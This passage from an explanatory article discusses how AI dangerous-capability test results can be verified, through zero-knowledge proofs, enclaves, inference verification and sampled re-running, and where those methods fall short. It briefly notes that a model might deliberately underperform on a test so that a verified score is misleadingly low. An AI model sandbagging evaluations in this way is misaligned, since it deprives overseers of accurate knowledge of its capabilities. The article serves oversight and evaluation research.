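At that rate, 200 questions of 1,000 tokens each, answers included, would take about half an hour. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also covers every token of a model's answer. Proofs for short written tests have therefore gone from infeasible to practical in about two years. Longer tasks will take more time than this estimate suggests, because FlashProve's figure is for texts of 1,024 tokens and the work per token grows with the length of the text. A simulated laboratory exercise that represents several weeks' work would be much harder to prove. *Sable*'s system is about as fast but does not yet hide the weights, so a developer with a secret model could not use it.

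A zero-knowledge proof can hide the questions from the public but not from the developer, which needs both the model and the questions to make the proof. The method therefore suits a developer's own closed test. An evaluator that wants to hide its questions from the developer needs an enclave or its own copy of the model. The proof can cover the model's answers and an autograder's scores, but it can't show that human graders, such as two virologists, scored the answers fairly.

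### Checking that users get the tested model

A correct test result can still mislead if the developer releases a different version of the model. Provable inference is a way to tie a model's outputs to a particular set of weights. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had built a prototype that runs this check on its production systems. The company also began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one harmless and extremely rare fault. It now calls the work "inference verification" because it thinks several methods can give enough assurance and "provable inference" suggests a narrower approach.

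So far this mainly helps Anthropic detect tampering with its own systems. The public would benefit only if outsiders could run the checks themselves. Anthropic explains in a description of its confidential computing plans that which environments are trusted ultimately depends on a keyserver, the computer that hands out decryption keys. Anthropic is exploring ways for other parties to validate the code and run their own keyservers. An evaluator with its own keyserver could withhold its questions from any software it had not approved.

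*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs that would let customers check individual responses without the company changing how it normally runs its models. Checking one proof takes about ten milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Song, an independent researcher working alone, calibrated the design on five models.

A method that needs less computing is to record the model's inputs and outputs, rerun a random sample of the inputs on the tested model and compare the outputs. If a company used a different model for 1 per cent of its responses, 300 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But the same model doesn't always produce exactly the same output, partly because chips may add numbers in a different order. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, researchers have a prototype that overcomes this problem.

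The weights are also only part of what users get. A company can change the hidden instructions or external filters without changing the weights, and GPT-6.2 Astra behaved very differently with its filters off. A useful proof would have to cover those parts too. Dangerous capability tests often use a version without safeguards, whose weights may differ from those of the released model. In that case, a fingerprint would show only that the two versions differ, and someone would still have to judge whether the test results apply to the released one.

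### When a correctly run test measures the wrong thing

South and colleagues accept that a proof of this kind is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the bread test asked only about flour, the developer could publish its fingerprint a year ahead, run it in an enclave and prove every answer, but the score would still not show whether the model helps beginners bake. If the prompts were poor, the answer key were wrong or the model deliberately underperformed, the proof would confirm a misleadingly low score.

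A developer can also report results selectively even when each has a valid proof. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which a leading AI company tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best result. In a danger test, a developer would be tempted to publish the lowest score. If scores from repeated runs of one model have a standard deviation of three points, the lowest of 27 will be about six points below the average. Each run could have a valid proof, so readers also need a log of all the runs.

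Supporters reply that these methods reduce how much people have to take on trust. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation's results and independence are hard to trust when the evaluator cannot keep its own material private. If an enclave protects the questions and a fingerprint fixes the thresholds, critics can concentrate on whether the test measures the danger instead of whether the company trained on the test or moved the cut-off.

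That reply is sound, but it mostly answers doubts that critics of biology tests have not raised. Ho and Berg could not tell what Anthropic's score in the acquisition trial meant, but they did not accuse the company of inventing it. A published scoring range would have helped them more than a proof.

The methods are most valuable when combined with human review. Two virologists could read the 200 questions once, then publish the test's fingerprint and their verdict on the test, including the steps it omits. For each new model, an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof could then show that the developer used exactly that test. The virologists would need to read it again only if the questions changed, or if new evidence about the threat or newer models cast doubt on their verdict.
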